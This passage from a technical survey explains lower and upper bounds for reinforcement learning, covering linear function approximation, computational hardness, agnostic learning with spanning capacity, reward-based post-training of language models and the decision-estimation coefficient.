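This family has the same weakness as the simple bandit. Because K = N, it does not rule out a guarantee that grows with K. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* reports later lower bounds that largely address this weakness. They are exponential in min{d, H} even when the number of actions is only polynomial in d, provided the learner sees the features only of states it has sampled. These bounds do not come with a constant value gap.

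The problem remains hard even when, for every state, some policy reaches it with certainty. Wang and colleagues describe a variant with this property, in which the secret action leads to a special state from which the learner can go anywhere. The learner can't make use of that state until it has found the secret action.

### The first exact bound

Weisz and colleagues had already proved a bound of order min{exp(c₂d), 2ᴴ}, for some constant c₂ > 0, that holds even when the learner has a simulator. Wang and colleagues' family, by contrast, would be easy with a simulator, because the learner could query the last step directly. Each ordinary action's reward there gives an exact linear equation for v_c, and d independent equations would determine the secret.

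To block this, Weisz and colleagues make the last step nearly uninformative. Their environment is a tree whose states record the actions so far, again with exponentially many actions and one secret. Transitions are deterministic, and so are all rewards except those for ordinary actions at the last step, which are tosses of biased coins. The biases depend so weakly on the secret that the learner needs a very large number of queries to detect any difference.

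Such tiny differences at the end can still produce a large loss at the start. Because the vectors are nearly orthogonal, the secret action's value can exceed the others by a multiple of what the learner can detect, without affecting what the learner observes when it takes another action. One step earlier, this larger value is part of the ordinary actions' future reward, and the gap can grow again by the same factor. That factor is (1 − γ)/(2γ), where γ is the bound on the inner products, so it is 1.5 when γ = 1/4. Over 20 steps, a gap of roughly 0.0001 at the end becomes a gap of 1/4 at the start.

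In the 2020 family, the learner can reach the last step but can hardly measure anything there, because the gap is exponentially small. The 2021 family is hard because the learner almost never gets to make the measurement, even though it would be easy to make.

Weisz and colleagues also give an upper bound. Fitting the values by least squares, working backwards from the last step, finds a policy within ε of the best using about H⁵dᴴ⁺¹/ε² simulator queries. This is a modest power of d when the horizon H is two or three, but it grows exponentially with H because fitting errors can grow at every step of the backward pass.

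### What makes learning possible again

Du and colleagues prove that a learner with both a simulator and a value gap needs a number of queries polynomial in d, H and 1/Δ, although neither assumption is enough alone. The learner starts at the last step, queries state-action pairs whose features cover the d directions well, and estimates the weights to an accuracy finer than half the gap. It then knows the best action in every state at that step, including states it has never queried. One step earlier, it queries an action and follows it with these best actions, so the total reward is an unbiased sample of Q*, which is the label it lacked before. Errors no longer build up, because a slightly wrong estimate still picks the right action.

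Together with the 2021 family, this shows that a learner that plays episodes can need exponentially more samples than one that queries a simulator. In environments with few states, the two need nearly the same number.

Determinism also helps, but the rewards may need to be deterministic as well as the transitions. Wen and Van Roy proved that if both are deterministic and Q* is exactly linear, a learner can limit itself to at most d suboptimal episodes. The family of problems from Weisz and colleagues differs from this setting only in the noise on its last reward, and that noise is enough to make the number of samples needed exponential. With a value gap, deterministic transitions are enough even if rewards are noisy.

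| Besides exactly linear Q* | Playing episodes | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | exponential | exponential |
| value gap | exponential | polynomial |
| deterministic transitions, noisy rewards | exponential | exponential |
| deterministic transitions and rewards | polynomial | polynomial |
| value gap and deterministic transitions | polynomial | polynomial |
| value gap and low variance | polynomial | polynomial |

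The *low-variance condition* in the last row limits how unevenly a policy's losses may fall. Take the states that a policy visits at some step, and let L be the amount by which the policy's value in such a state falls short of the optimum. The condition requires

average of L² ≤ C_var × (average of L)²

for every policy and step, with a moderate constant C_var. If all the losses occur in a fraction q of the visits, C_var must be at least 1/q. In the 2021 family with H = 20, at most one episode in 524,288 is still running at the last step, so a policy that errs there forces C_var to be at least 524,288. The condition excludes the very feature that makes the family hard, namely large losses in places that the learner almost never sees.

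Wang and colleagues prove that a value gap and low variance allow learning from polynomially many episodes, with no dependence on the number of actions. An earlier algorithm tried all actions equally often, which is infeasible when there are exponentially many. Theirs uses *optimal experiment design* to choose, in each state, a distribution over actions whose features cover the possible directions. Low variance can be replaced with a condition on the features called *hypercontractivity*, which requires their fourth moment in any direction to be at most a constant times the square of their second moment, as it is for Gaussian distributions. Like low variance, this condition limits the effect of rare states.

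Under the stronger assumption that the action values of every policy are linear in the features, a simulator is enough even without a gap. Weisz and colleagues cite results showing that if the features represent these values to within an error of η, polynomially many queries achieve a shortfall of order √d × η, but achieving a shortfall of order η can take exponentially many.

The learner can also benefit if the state values V*, as well as Q*, are linear in known features. *Exponential Hardness* cites two algorithms that need only polynomially many samples in this case. One requires the features of the whole environment in advance, and the other requires an environment with a small constant number of actions. The 2021 family nearly satisfies the assumption, since V* in state i is 1/3 + ⟨v_i, v_c⟩, which is linear in v_i, except in the secret's state, where the formula gives 4/3 and the true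 value is 1/8. Because this exception is in a different state in each model, an exact linear description of V* would take almost as many features as there are models.

### Few samples, but too much computation

These bounds all concern the number of samples, but for linear values, computation can be the obstacle even where few samples are enough. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first proved this, using a construction that turns a logical formula into an environment. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the variables, and an action flips one variable in the first clause that the assignment violates. The rewards favour reaching a satisfying assignment quickly, but they are too noisy to provide much guidance on the way.

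A learner with unlimited computing time does not need that guidance. It can compute an assignment that satisfies every clause it has seen and query that state. The state either is a solution or reveals a new clause, so the learner needs at most about as many queries as there are clauses. The hard part is solving the formula, whereas in Wang and colleagues' family it is collecting the information, because no computation can extract the secret from observations that do not depend on it.

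The 2023 paper, *Exponential Hardness*, strengthened the result by giving the final reward an exponentially small mean, so that a learner sees nothing but zeros unless it plays exponentially many times. Under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time

exp(min{d^(1/4), H^(1/4)})

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The paper's own algorithm takes about exp(min{d, √H}). Noise is decisive here as well, since time of order dH is enough if the rewards are deterministic.

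These results assume only that the optimal values are linear. If the action values of all policies are linear, a fast algorithm exists for learners with a simulator. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, October 2025) studies an intermediate assumption, *partial q^π-realizability*, which means that the action values are linear for every policy in a given set. The learner may use a simulator and has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set.

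There are two theorems, for different sets of policies. The first set contains *greedy* policies, which score each action by a linear function of a second group of features and take the action with the highest score. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in this set is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The second set contains *softmax* policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of such scores. Assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, the second theorem rules out algorithms whose running time is substantially below exp(d^(1/3)) for a small enough ε.

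### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's refutation of that hypothesis, described in the section on few hidden states, was not the only one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm, which even counts the solutions. The computational results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support:

| Result | Assumption | Status since October 2026 |
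|---|---|---|
| Sample bounds of Du and colleagues, Weisz and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues | none | proved |
| *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*: no polynomial time | NP ≠ RP | unaffected |
| *Exponential Hardness*: exponential time | randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | unsupported |
| Karimi and Tan, greedy policies: no polynomial time | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
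| Karimi and Tan, softmax policies: exponential time | randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | unsupported |

RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with one-sided error. The sample bounds do not depend on the hypothesis, because they rest on what a learner can observe, which a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not change.

The unsupported results may still be true, a point Lance Fortnow makes about the hypothesis's consequences in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The translation from formulas to environments is still valid, so a fast enough reinforcement learner would still give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The new algorithms are also only slightly faster than exponential. One could instead assume that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2 to the power of n^0.99, which OpenAI's algorithm does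 not contradict. The same translations would then give almost the same lower bounds, with the exponent in the 2023 theorem falling from 1/4 to just below it.

The refutation changes even less in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

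## A small class of policies, and a pretrained policy as a starting point

The learners in the earlier sections had a list of models or value functions, but some learners have only a list of N policies, such as all the settings of a neural network that turns camera images into actions. Such a learner cannot assume that any policy on the list is optimal, so it aims to come within ε of the best one listed, which is called *agnostic* learning. Proposition 1 of the 2016 paper rules out a guarantee polynomial in K, H and log N that holds for every list, but some very long lists are easy to learn from. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023), Jia, Li and colleagues looked for a property of the list that separates easy lists from hard ones in every environment.

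### Spanning capacity

In a deterministic environment, each policy follows a single path from the start state, so it reaches one state-action pair at each step. The *spanning capacity* of a list of policies depends only on the list. It is the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies can reach at any one step, in any deterministic environment with the given states and actions.

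Let K = 2 and H = 20, and suppose the list contains one policy for every sequence of actions. In a binary tree, each of these 1,048,576 policies ends on a different branch, so the capacity is 1,048,576.

Now suppose each step has a million possible states, and each policy takes action 1 in one state of its own and action 0 everywhere else. There are 20 million of these *singleton* policies. In any deterministic environment, a singleton follows the same path as the policy that always takes action 0, unless its special state is on that path. If it is, the singleton takes action 1 there, at one of the 20 steps, and action 0 from then on. There are therefore at most 21 different paths, and the capacity is H + 1 = 21.

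The length of the list is a poor guide to its capacity. Suppose the policies can choose freely in one designated state per step but must take action 0 in all others. This again gives 1,048,576 policies, but each step adds at most one new branch, so the capacity is only 21.

The capacity never exceeds N, Kᴴ or S × K. Jia and colleagues also proved that the capacity equals the list's highest coverability across all environments, including those with random transitions.

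### The cost with a simulator

Write cap for the spanning capacity. If the learner can query a simulator at any state and action, the number of queries it needs is at most of order

H × cap × ln(N/δ)/ε²

and at least of order cap × ln(1/δ)/ε². The capacity therefore settles the cost for every list, up to a factor of about H log N.

The upper bound uses the reusable trajectories of Kearns, Mansour and Ng. When the learner first needs the outcome of an action in some state, it queries the simulator and records the answer, which it reuses for every policy that takes that action there. The recorded answers describe a deterministic environment in which the policies on the list reach at most H × cap state-action pairs, so H × cap queries are enough to run every policy once. The learner repeats the procedure with fresh queries and averages the results.

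For the singletons with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 4,100 repetitions of at most 420 queries each are enough, or about 1.7 million queries in total. Trying the 20 million policies one at a time would take 82 billion episodes.

The lower bound takes the deterministic environment in which the policies on the list reach the most state-action pairs, and gives one of those pairs a slightly higher probability of reward. This is the hidden-leaf problem again, except that the number of leaves is cap instead of Kᴴ.

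### Locks that the learner never sees twice

A learner that plays episodes has the same guarantee if transitions are deterministic, because it can return to a state by repeating its actions. With random transitions, it may need far more samples. Jia and colleagues proved this with an environment made of 2²ᴴ combination locks, about 1.1 trillion for H = 20. Each episode starts in a random lock. In a fraction of order ε of the locks, following the best policy on the list to the end earns a reward with probability 3/4, and any mistake lowers this to 1/2. In all other locks, the probability is 1/2 whatever the learner does.

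As on the hidden path, the learner cannot tell from a single visit whether it has made a mistake. With a simulator, it could find out by returning to the same lock many times. Without one, it can expect fewer than one repeated lock in a million episodes. The policies on the list also disagree in so many states that an episode played with one of them reveals little about the others.

For a suitable whole number ℓ, the list has about 1/ε^ℓ policies and a capacity of at most order H^(4ℓ+2). The learner needs on the order of min{1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3)} episodes. If ε = 2^(−√H) and ℓ = √H, this number is exponential in H and grows faster than any polynomial in the capacity, H and 1/ε. Ignoring constants, the bound on the capacity falls below 2^(H/3) only once H exceeds about 32,500, so the separation appears only in very long episodes. Jia and colleagues used a random construction to prove that such lists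 exist and left an explicit construction as an open problem.

### The sunflower condition

Singletons are easy even without a simulator. The learner plays H + 1 core policies equally often. One always takes action 0, and each of the other H takes action 1 at a different step, whatever the state, and action 0 at all other steps. Whatever a singleton does in an episode, one of the core policies would have done the same, so on average one episode in 21 tests any given singleton.

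The *sunflower condition* generalises this. It requires a core of B policies and, for each policy on the list, a set of at most D special states. Any stretch of behaviour that a listed policy can produce must either match a core policy or pass through one of the listed policy's special states after the first step. For policies that take action 1 in at most two states, the same 21 core policies work, with those states as the special ones.

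Jia and colleagues' algorithm, POPLER, first finds out which special states a policy can reach with probability of at least order ε/D. It can ignore the others at little cost. It then reweights the core data to estimate how likely each policy is to move from one special state to the next and how much reward it collects on the way. This gives a small chain of at most D + 2 states for each policy, from which POPLER computes the policy's value. The number of episodes is at most of order

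(1/ε² + H D⁶ cap/ε⁴) × B² × log(N/δ)

For the two-state policies with H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10¹² before constants and logarithms, compared with 10⁸ for random play. It is smaller than the figure for random play from H = 40 onward. Neither low capacity nor the sunflower condition is enough alone. It is an open question whether a learner needs both, since some weaker condition might replace them.

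### What other kinds of access add

Li's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows that a simple environment does not always help a learner with a simulator when the list of policies has a large capacity. Li describes an environment with constant coverability in which the number of queries still grows with the capacity, which is exponential in H. Xie and colleagues showed that a learner with suitable value functions can take advantage of low coverability, so a learner with only a list of policies is at a disadvantage.

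Suppose the learner can ask for an expert's value of any action in any state. If the expert's policy is on the list, the learner needs a number of samples polynomial in K, H and log N. Otherwise, it may need a number at least proportional to the capacity.

Li also considers a learner that can start episodes from a distribution that covers the environment well. This is not enough in the agnostic case either, but if the learner can also return to any state it has already seen, it can learn Block MDPs from polynomially many samples. The bound depends on the same strict coverage of next states that Xie and Jiang required of a dataset. As *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the learner has no list of decoders, unlike in most earlier work on Block MDPs.

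### A language model that earns a reward only for the right answer

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its actions are the K tokens of its vocabulary, and its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this to a bandit problem with sparse rewards and rare successes.

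If exactly one answer of H tokens is right, the problem is the hidden-leaf tree without noise. A random guess succeeds with probability K⁻ᴴ, which is about 10⁻⁹⁴ for a vocabulary of K = 50,000 tokens and H = 20.

A pretrained model is a better starting point. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce a right answer, and about 3/p to produce one with 95 per cent probability. For p = 0.01, these are 100 and 299 attempts. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the reward multiplies each update, so failed attempts, which earn zero reward, do not change the model.

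The length of the answer still matters because p usually depends on it. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, a 20-token answer takes about 87 attempts on average, and a 200-token answer takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹. To keep p at 0.01 for 200 tokens, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.977.

### How the pretrained model limits the search

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts separately the answers a learner has to check and the answers it has to generate. Checking may require a person or a slow program, while generating takes only computation. The learner maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pretrained model, a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from that model. The *coverage coefficient* C_cov is the largest ratio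 of an answer's probability under the best policy for this objective to its probability under the pretrained model.

With a single right answer, C_cov is the best policy's success probability divided by p. For p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, the best policy succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time and C_cov is about 998,000, close to 1/p. Raising β to 0.1 strengthens the penalty and lowers the best policy's success rate to about 2 per cent.

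The policies in their theorems multiply the pretrained probability of an answer y to a prompt x by exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β), up to normalisation, with d features φ and unknown weights θ. For rewards between 0 and 1, there are two main results:

- *Lower bound.* If d is at least 1/β³, an algorithm that checks fewer than one eighth of all possible answers must generate at least of order min{C_cov, exp(1/(2β))} answers in the worst case.
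- *Upper bound.* Their algorithm SpannerSampling comes within ε of the best policy after checking about d² log²(1/δ)/(β min{ε, β}) answers and generating about C_cov/β² times the square of that number, up to logarithmic factors.

The number of checks does not depend on coverage because the features relate the rewards of different answers. SpannerSampling first generates many answers but checks only those whose features differ enough from the ones already checked. With d features, only a limited number of answers can meet this condition. It then estimates θ by least squares and explores with a policy that does not use these estimates where the features are unfamiliar. In the lower bound, one answer is hidden, and the learner must either search an exponential number of weight vectors or sample until that answer appears.

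According to a third theorem, an algorithm that explores only with policies of the above form cannot both run fast and use few checks. The proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm refuted in October 2026. The theorem is therefore unsupported for now, like the two results in the previous section that relied on the same hypothesis.

Exploring token by token can reduce the amount of generation. If the best policy can choose each token with probabilities of this exponential form, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues needs an amount of generation that grows polynomially with the largest ratio for a single token, instead of with C_cov. This ratio can be at most 2 even when C_cov is 2ᴴ, which is about a million for H = 20. The algorithm returns to partial answers it has already written and learns the last token first.

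*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how pretraining produces coverage. It measures the share of good answers that are at least n times less likely under the pretrained model than under the data the model learned from. The paper proves that *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the best, succeeds if and only if this share is small.

The usual measure of pretraining, how well the model predicts the next token, can be misleading here. Suppose an answer appears once in 10,000 examples and the model was trained on only 1,000. Its training data probably didn't include that answer, so it may give the answer probability zero. That makes the divergence from the data infinite, even though the model misses only 0.01 per cent of the answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that the divergence can grow in proportion to H, while coverage doesn't have this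 dependence.

### Questions that the pretrained model almost never solves

An average success rate can obscure prompts that a model has almost no chance of solving. Suppose a model succeeds with probability 0.01 on nine tenths of the prompts and 10⁻⁹ on the rest. With a thousand attempts per prompt, it will solve nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, describe this with a *likelihood quantile* Q(ε), the success probability that the model exceeds on all but a share ε of the prompts. In the example, Q(0.2) is 0.01 but Q(0.05) is 10⁻⁹. They assume one right answer per prompt and a linear rule that gives each correct next token a score at least γ above every alternative. A policy-gradient method then reaches an average error of ε with about

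(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε)/γ²

checks, up to logarithmic factors. When 1/Q(ε) exceeds Kᴴ, the bound contains Kᴴ instead. Their lower bound matches in the worst case. So an error of 20 per cent takes on the order of 100/γ² checks in the example, and an error of 5 per cent takes a billion/γ².

A better pretraining method does not generally avoid this. If a model is pretrained on fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) correct answers, there are problems where Q(ε) is at most K⁻ᴴ, whatever the pretraining method. With more examples, stochastic gradient descent already achieves an error of about ε, so training with rewards can add little improvement.

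Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also estimated the quantile for the language model Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems. The fully trained version did better than the base version over most of the range, but both had an estimated success probability of zero on the hardest problems. This agrees with the theory, though the true probabilities may be very small rather than zero, since the estimates come from a finite number of attempts.

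### One reward per answer or one per step

If the checker also judged each partial answer, the hidden leaf would become a combination lock again, and the learner would need at most K tries to find each token. Under the same assumptions as before, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that about (HK + 1/ε)/γ² checks are enough. For K = 50,000 and H = 20, HK is one million, while Kᴴ is about 10⁹⁴.

Experiments had already favoured step-by-step feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on judgments of each step with reward models trained on judgments of the whole solution. Each model was used to pick the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the models trained on step judgments did better at every amount of training data tested.

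Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that such gaps probably come from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in final rewards. Their learner has n recorded episodes, each with only its total reward, and a list of N candidate reward functions that contains the true one. It picks the function whose sums over the episodes best fit the totals. For any policy, the resulting error in its estimated value is at most of order

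H^(3/2) × √(C ln(N/δ)/n)

where C is the concentrability coefficient of the data for that policy. The learner can then fill in the missing rewards and use any method designed for step-by-step rewards.

This is surprising because C concerns single steps. In an environment with one state per step, two actions and H = 20, each action makes up half of the data from random play at every step. No policy can take an action more than twice as often as that, so C = 2, but a particular sequence of 20 actions appears on average only once in 1,048,576 episodes.

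This advantage disappears for a language model, because the state contains everything written so far and the last state-action pair is therefore the entire answer. If the data come from a pretrained model that succeeds with probability p, a policy that always gives the one right answer has C of at least 1/p. The theorem is therefore consistent with the exponential lower bounds.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to learners that collect their own data. If the class of value functions is complete and the true reward function is in a known class, about C d H³/ε² episodes with only final rewards are enough, where C is now the coverability and d measures the size of the classes. This is about H times as many as with step-by-step rewards. With deterministic transitions, the learner needs only a class that contains Q*. But in the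 tree of all possible answers, the coverability of a rich class of policies can be as high as Kᴴ, so these theorems do not guarantee a short search.

They also found a case where learning from only the total reward takes exponentially more episodes than learning from a reward after each step. It has two steps, known transitions and rewards that depend on d features. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. With only the total, any algorithm that comes within 0.1 of the best value with probability 3/4 needs a number of episodes exponential in d. The total behaves like the reward of a bandit in which most actions look the same and only those close to a hidden direction give a higher reward.

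### Where the analogy with the hidden path breaks

The 2016 proof draws the secret uniformly from all Kᴴ sequences. Pretraining cannot help there, because a model's probabilities for all answers add up to 1, so its success probability averaged over all secrets is exactly K⁻ᴴ. But answers to real questions resemble text the model has already seen, so its success probability p can be far above K⁻ᴴ.

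A correct answer is also easier to recognise than the secret path. When ε = 0.1, confirming the right sequence on the path takes more than 40 episodes, whereas a reliable checker identifies a right answer at once, and the model can then imitate it. Many token sequences may count as right, such as all derivations that end in the correct number, and the chance of sampling a right answer is the sum of their probabilities.

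The largest difference is that a language model trains on many prompts. Each failed attempt on the hidden path rules out one sequence and doesn't make the others easier to find, but a language model's success on easy prompts can improve it on hard ones. If training on easy prompts raised the probability of each correct token from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected number of attempts at a 200-token answer would fall from 2.4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.4 billion. At 0.977, it would be about 105. Learning to answer the question may therefore take fewer attempts than the 1/p expected at the start of training.

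How far this improvement can spread across prompts depends on what they have in common. The worst-case bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu holds even though one linear rule governs all their prompts, so some questions still take exponentially many checks despite this shared structure. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists an open problem of determining when right-or-wrong rewards are enough and when a model needs richer feedback.

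## One quantity behind the hard families

The lower bounds in the earlier sections come from separate constructions, but many of their proofs take the same step. They consider how the learner behaves in a reference environment that gives no hint of the secret, then pick the model that this behaviour tests least. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) turned this step into a number, the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), that one can compute for any list of models. The DEC gives a lower bound for every algorithm, and an algorithm that comes close to this bound when log N is moderate.

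### Regret and squared Hellinger distance

The theory is stated in terms of regret, the total reward lost while learning, which can be converted into the episode counts used so far. If a learner's regret over T episodes is at most εT, then a policy chosen at random from the T it played has an expected shortfall of at most ε. A regret of √(NT) therefore corresponds to N/ε² episodes.

The coefficient also needs a measure of how much two models' predictions differ. Each model M and policy π determine a probability distribution M(π) over everything the learner sees in an episode. The *squared Hellinger distance* between two distributions P and Q is

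D²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if no outcome is possible under both. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, it is about 0.0101. More generally, it is about Δ² for a fair coin and one with bias 1/2 + Δ, if Δ is small. The Kullback-Leibler divergence in the earlier proofs can be infinite, but this distance never exceeds 2.

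### A game between the learner and an adversary

The coefficient is the value of a game that starts from a reference model M₀, which one can think of as the learner's current guess. The learner chooses a probability distribution p over policies. An adversary who knows p then chooses the true model M from the list. The learner pays its shortfall in M, but it receives a credit of λ for each unit of squared Hellinger distance between what it sees and what M₀ predicted:

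DEC(λ) = min over p, max over M, of the average over π drawn from p of [shortfall of π in M − λ × D²(M(π), M₀(π))]

The number λ is how much regret the learner accepts in exchange for evidence that its guess is wrong. The coefficient of a list is the largest value of this game over all reference models.

The two-model list from the first section shows the trade-off. Going left is worth 0.60 in the original table and 0.40 in the copy, and going right is worth 0.50 in both. The squared Hellinger distance between the models is 0.176 for left and 0 for right.

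Suppose λ = 10 and the learner's guess is the copy, where right is better. If the learner always goes right, the adversary picks the original table, where the learner loses 0.1 per episode and never discovers that its guess is wrong. If it goes left with probability q, it loses 0.1q in the copy and 0.1(1 − q) − 1.76q in the original table. The two losses are equal at q ≈ 0.051, which gives the game a value of about 0.005. The learner should therefore test its guess by going left about once in 20 episodes. If its guess is the original table, left is both the best action and the informative one, and the value is zero.

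### The calculation for N hidden paths

Let M₀ be the all-noise environment from the 2016 proof, and let the adversary choose both the secret path and the gap Δ between the coins. Whatever distribution the learner chooses, it gives some path a probability of at most 1/N. The adversary makes that path the secret. The learner's average shortfall is then at least Δ(1 − 1/N). Its average information is at most about Δ²/N, because the other paths end in a fair coin in both environments. For large N this gives

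DEC(λ) ≥ Δ − λΔ²/N

approximately. The right-hand side is largest at Δ = N/(2λ), where it equals N/(4λ). For N = 2²⁰ and Δ = 0.1, this corresponds to λ ≈ 5.2 million. Even at that price for information, the value of the game is 0.05, half the gap. With a cruder bound on the distance that holds for every gap, Foster and colleagues obtain N/(48λ).

They contrast this with a learner that finds out after every episode the reward each of the N paths would have given, as in supervised learning. That learner can play the path it guesses is best, since it gets the same information whichever path it plays. The coefficient is then at most 1/λ, however long the list is.

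The type of noise also matters. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with N arms in which the wrong arms have normally distributed rewards with mean 1/2, while the best arm's reward is 0 or 1 with mean 3/4. A reward of exactly 0 or 1 identifies the best arm, so the squared distance for that arm is 2 and the calculation gives 1/4 − 2λ/N, which is positive only when λ is below N/8. Trying each arm once is enough, so the regret is of order N however large T becomes. A coefficient that compared only average rewards would not capture this effect of the noise.

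### The lower bound for every algorithm

Foster and colleagues prove that for any list and any algorithm, the regret on some model is at least of order

max over λ of min{T × DEC(λ), λ}

up to logarithmic factors, provided the adversary chooses only among models close to the reference.

The proof generalises the 2016 argument. Run the algorithm in the reference environment and average its choices over the T episodes, which gives a distribution p over policies. By the definition of the coefficient, the list contains a model M with

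average shortfall of p in M ≥ DEC(λ) + λ × (average information)

This inequality describes how the learner behaves in M₀, but the learner's regret depends on how it behaves in M. If it gets little information that distinguishes M from M₀, it behaves similarly in both, so its regret in M is at least about T × DEC(λ). If it gets more, the second term makes up for the difference in behaviour.

The second term is large enough only under a *localisation condition*. In the expected-regret version of the theorem, this condition limits the difference between a policy's shortfalls in M and M₀ to about λ/T. On the hidden path, all shortfalls are zero in the all-noise environment and at most Δ in M, so Δ = N/(2λ) must be at most about λ/T. That requires λ to be of order √(NT), so the bound T × N/(4λ) is also of order √(NT). The corresponding gap is of order √(N/T), which is roughly the largest gap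 that T episodes can't reliably detect, according to the 2016 bound.

The 2021 theorem requires the reference model to be on the list. The all-noise environment is not one of the Kᴴ hidden-path models, so using it as the reference means adding it to the list. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) instead allows any mixture of the listed models as the reference. A mixture that draws a new secret path for every episode is almost pure noise. With a gap of 0.1 and a million paths, each path gives a reward with probability 0.5000001. References outside the set of mixtures add little, since Foster and Rakhlin prove that they raise the coefficient no more than dividing λ by four would.

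A theorem this general has poor constants, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge. For N = 2²⁰, it implies that a learner needs at least about 20,000 episodes to bring its average shortfall below 0.01. The direct argument from 2016 gives a lower bound of 16 million episodes.

Bounds on expected regret can also hide rare failures. *Risk Level Dependent Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that depend explicitly on the failure probability δ. For two arms whose rewards have variance 1, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 91 over 10,000 rounds with probability 0.95, or below about 166 with probability 0.999.

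### The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm

The same game tells a learner how to explore. The *Estimation-to-Decisions* algorithm (E2D) of Foster and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the true model from all episodes so far. For a finite list, the estimate is a mixture that weights each model by the probability it gave to the data.
2. Solve the game with this estimate as the reference M₀.
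3. Draw a policy from the resulting distribution p and play one episode.

The analysis is short. The true model is one of the adversary's options, so the learner's average shortfall in an episode is at most DEC(λ) plus λ times the squared distance between the truth and the estimate. Adding up the episodes gives

regret ≤ T × DEC(λ) + λ × (total estimation error)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the total estimation error is at most ln N + 2 ln(1/δ), no matter how many episodes the learner plays. For N = 2²⁰ and δ = 0.05, this is about 19.9. As in supervised learning, the same data can be used to test every model on the list, because each model predicts what the learner should see under the policy it just played. The estimate may still be wrong about policies the learner has not tried, and the game determines how often to try them.

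Apart from its effect on the coefficient, the length of the list matters only through this logarithm. If the learner sees the reward every path would have given, the coefficient is at most 1/λ, and choosing the best λ bounds the regret by 2√(19.9T). The average shortfall drops below 0.1 after about 7,900 episodes. On the hidden path the coefficient is at most N/λ, and the same calculation gives 7,900 × N, or about 8.3 billion episodes. Both figures are within a factor of about 2.3 of those from the first section, which were 3,510 examples for supervised learning and 3.7 billion episodes for trying every model. The estimation term is the same in both cases, so the difference in episodes comes entirely from the coefficient.

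For separate paths or arms, a simple rule called *inverse gap weighting* achieves the bound N/λ without solving the game exactly. It plays path i with probability

1/(c + 2λ × estimated gap of path i)

where the gap is the difference between the best path's estimated reward and that of path i, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three paths with estimated rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and λ = 50. The learner then plays the first path 82 per cent of the time and each of the others 9 per cent. In general, the game ranges over all policies and all models, and solving it may take far too long. For environments with few visible states, Foster and colleagues give a version of the rule that runs in polynomial time.

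### Reading the families through the coefficient

The table shows the coefficient and the resulting lower bound on regret, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here c is a small positive constant.

| Family | DEC(λ) | Regret over T episodes |
|---|---|---|
| N paths, all rewards visible | 1/λ | √T |
| Hidden path, N = Kᴴ | N/λ | √(NT) |
| All environments with S visible states | HSK/λ | √(HSKT) |
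| Linear Q*, d features | constant until λ reaches min{2ᴴ, 2^(cd)} | min{2ᴴ, 2^(cd), T} |
| Linear Q*, deterministic transitions and rewards | constant until λ reaches about d | min{d, T} |

In the last two rows, the coefficient stays at a constant until λ reaches a threshold, instead of shrinking gradually. The learner therefore keeps losing a constant fraction of the reward per episode until its total loss reaches that threshold. Foster and colleagues shorten the exponential threshold to 2ᵈ. Their constants are again very loose, and with 4,000 features the general theorem gives no useful bound, whereas Wang and colleagues' proof covers 50,000 episodes.

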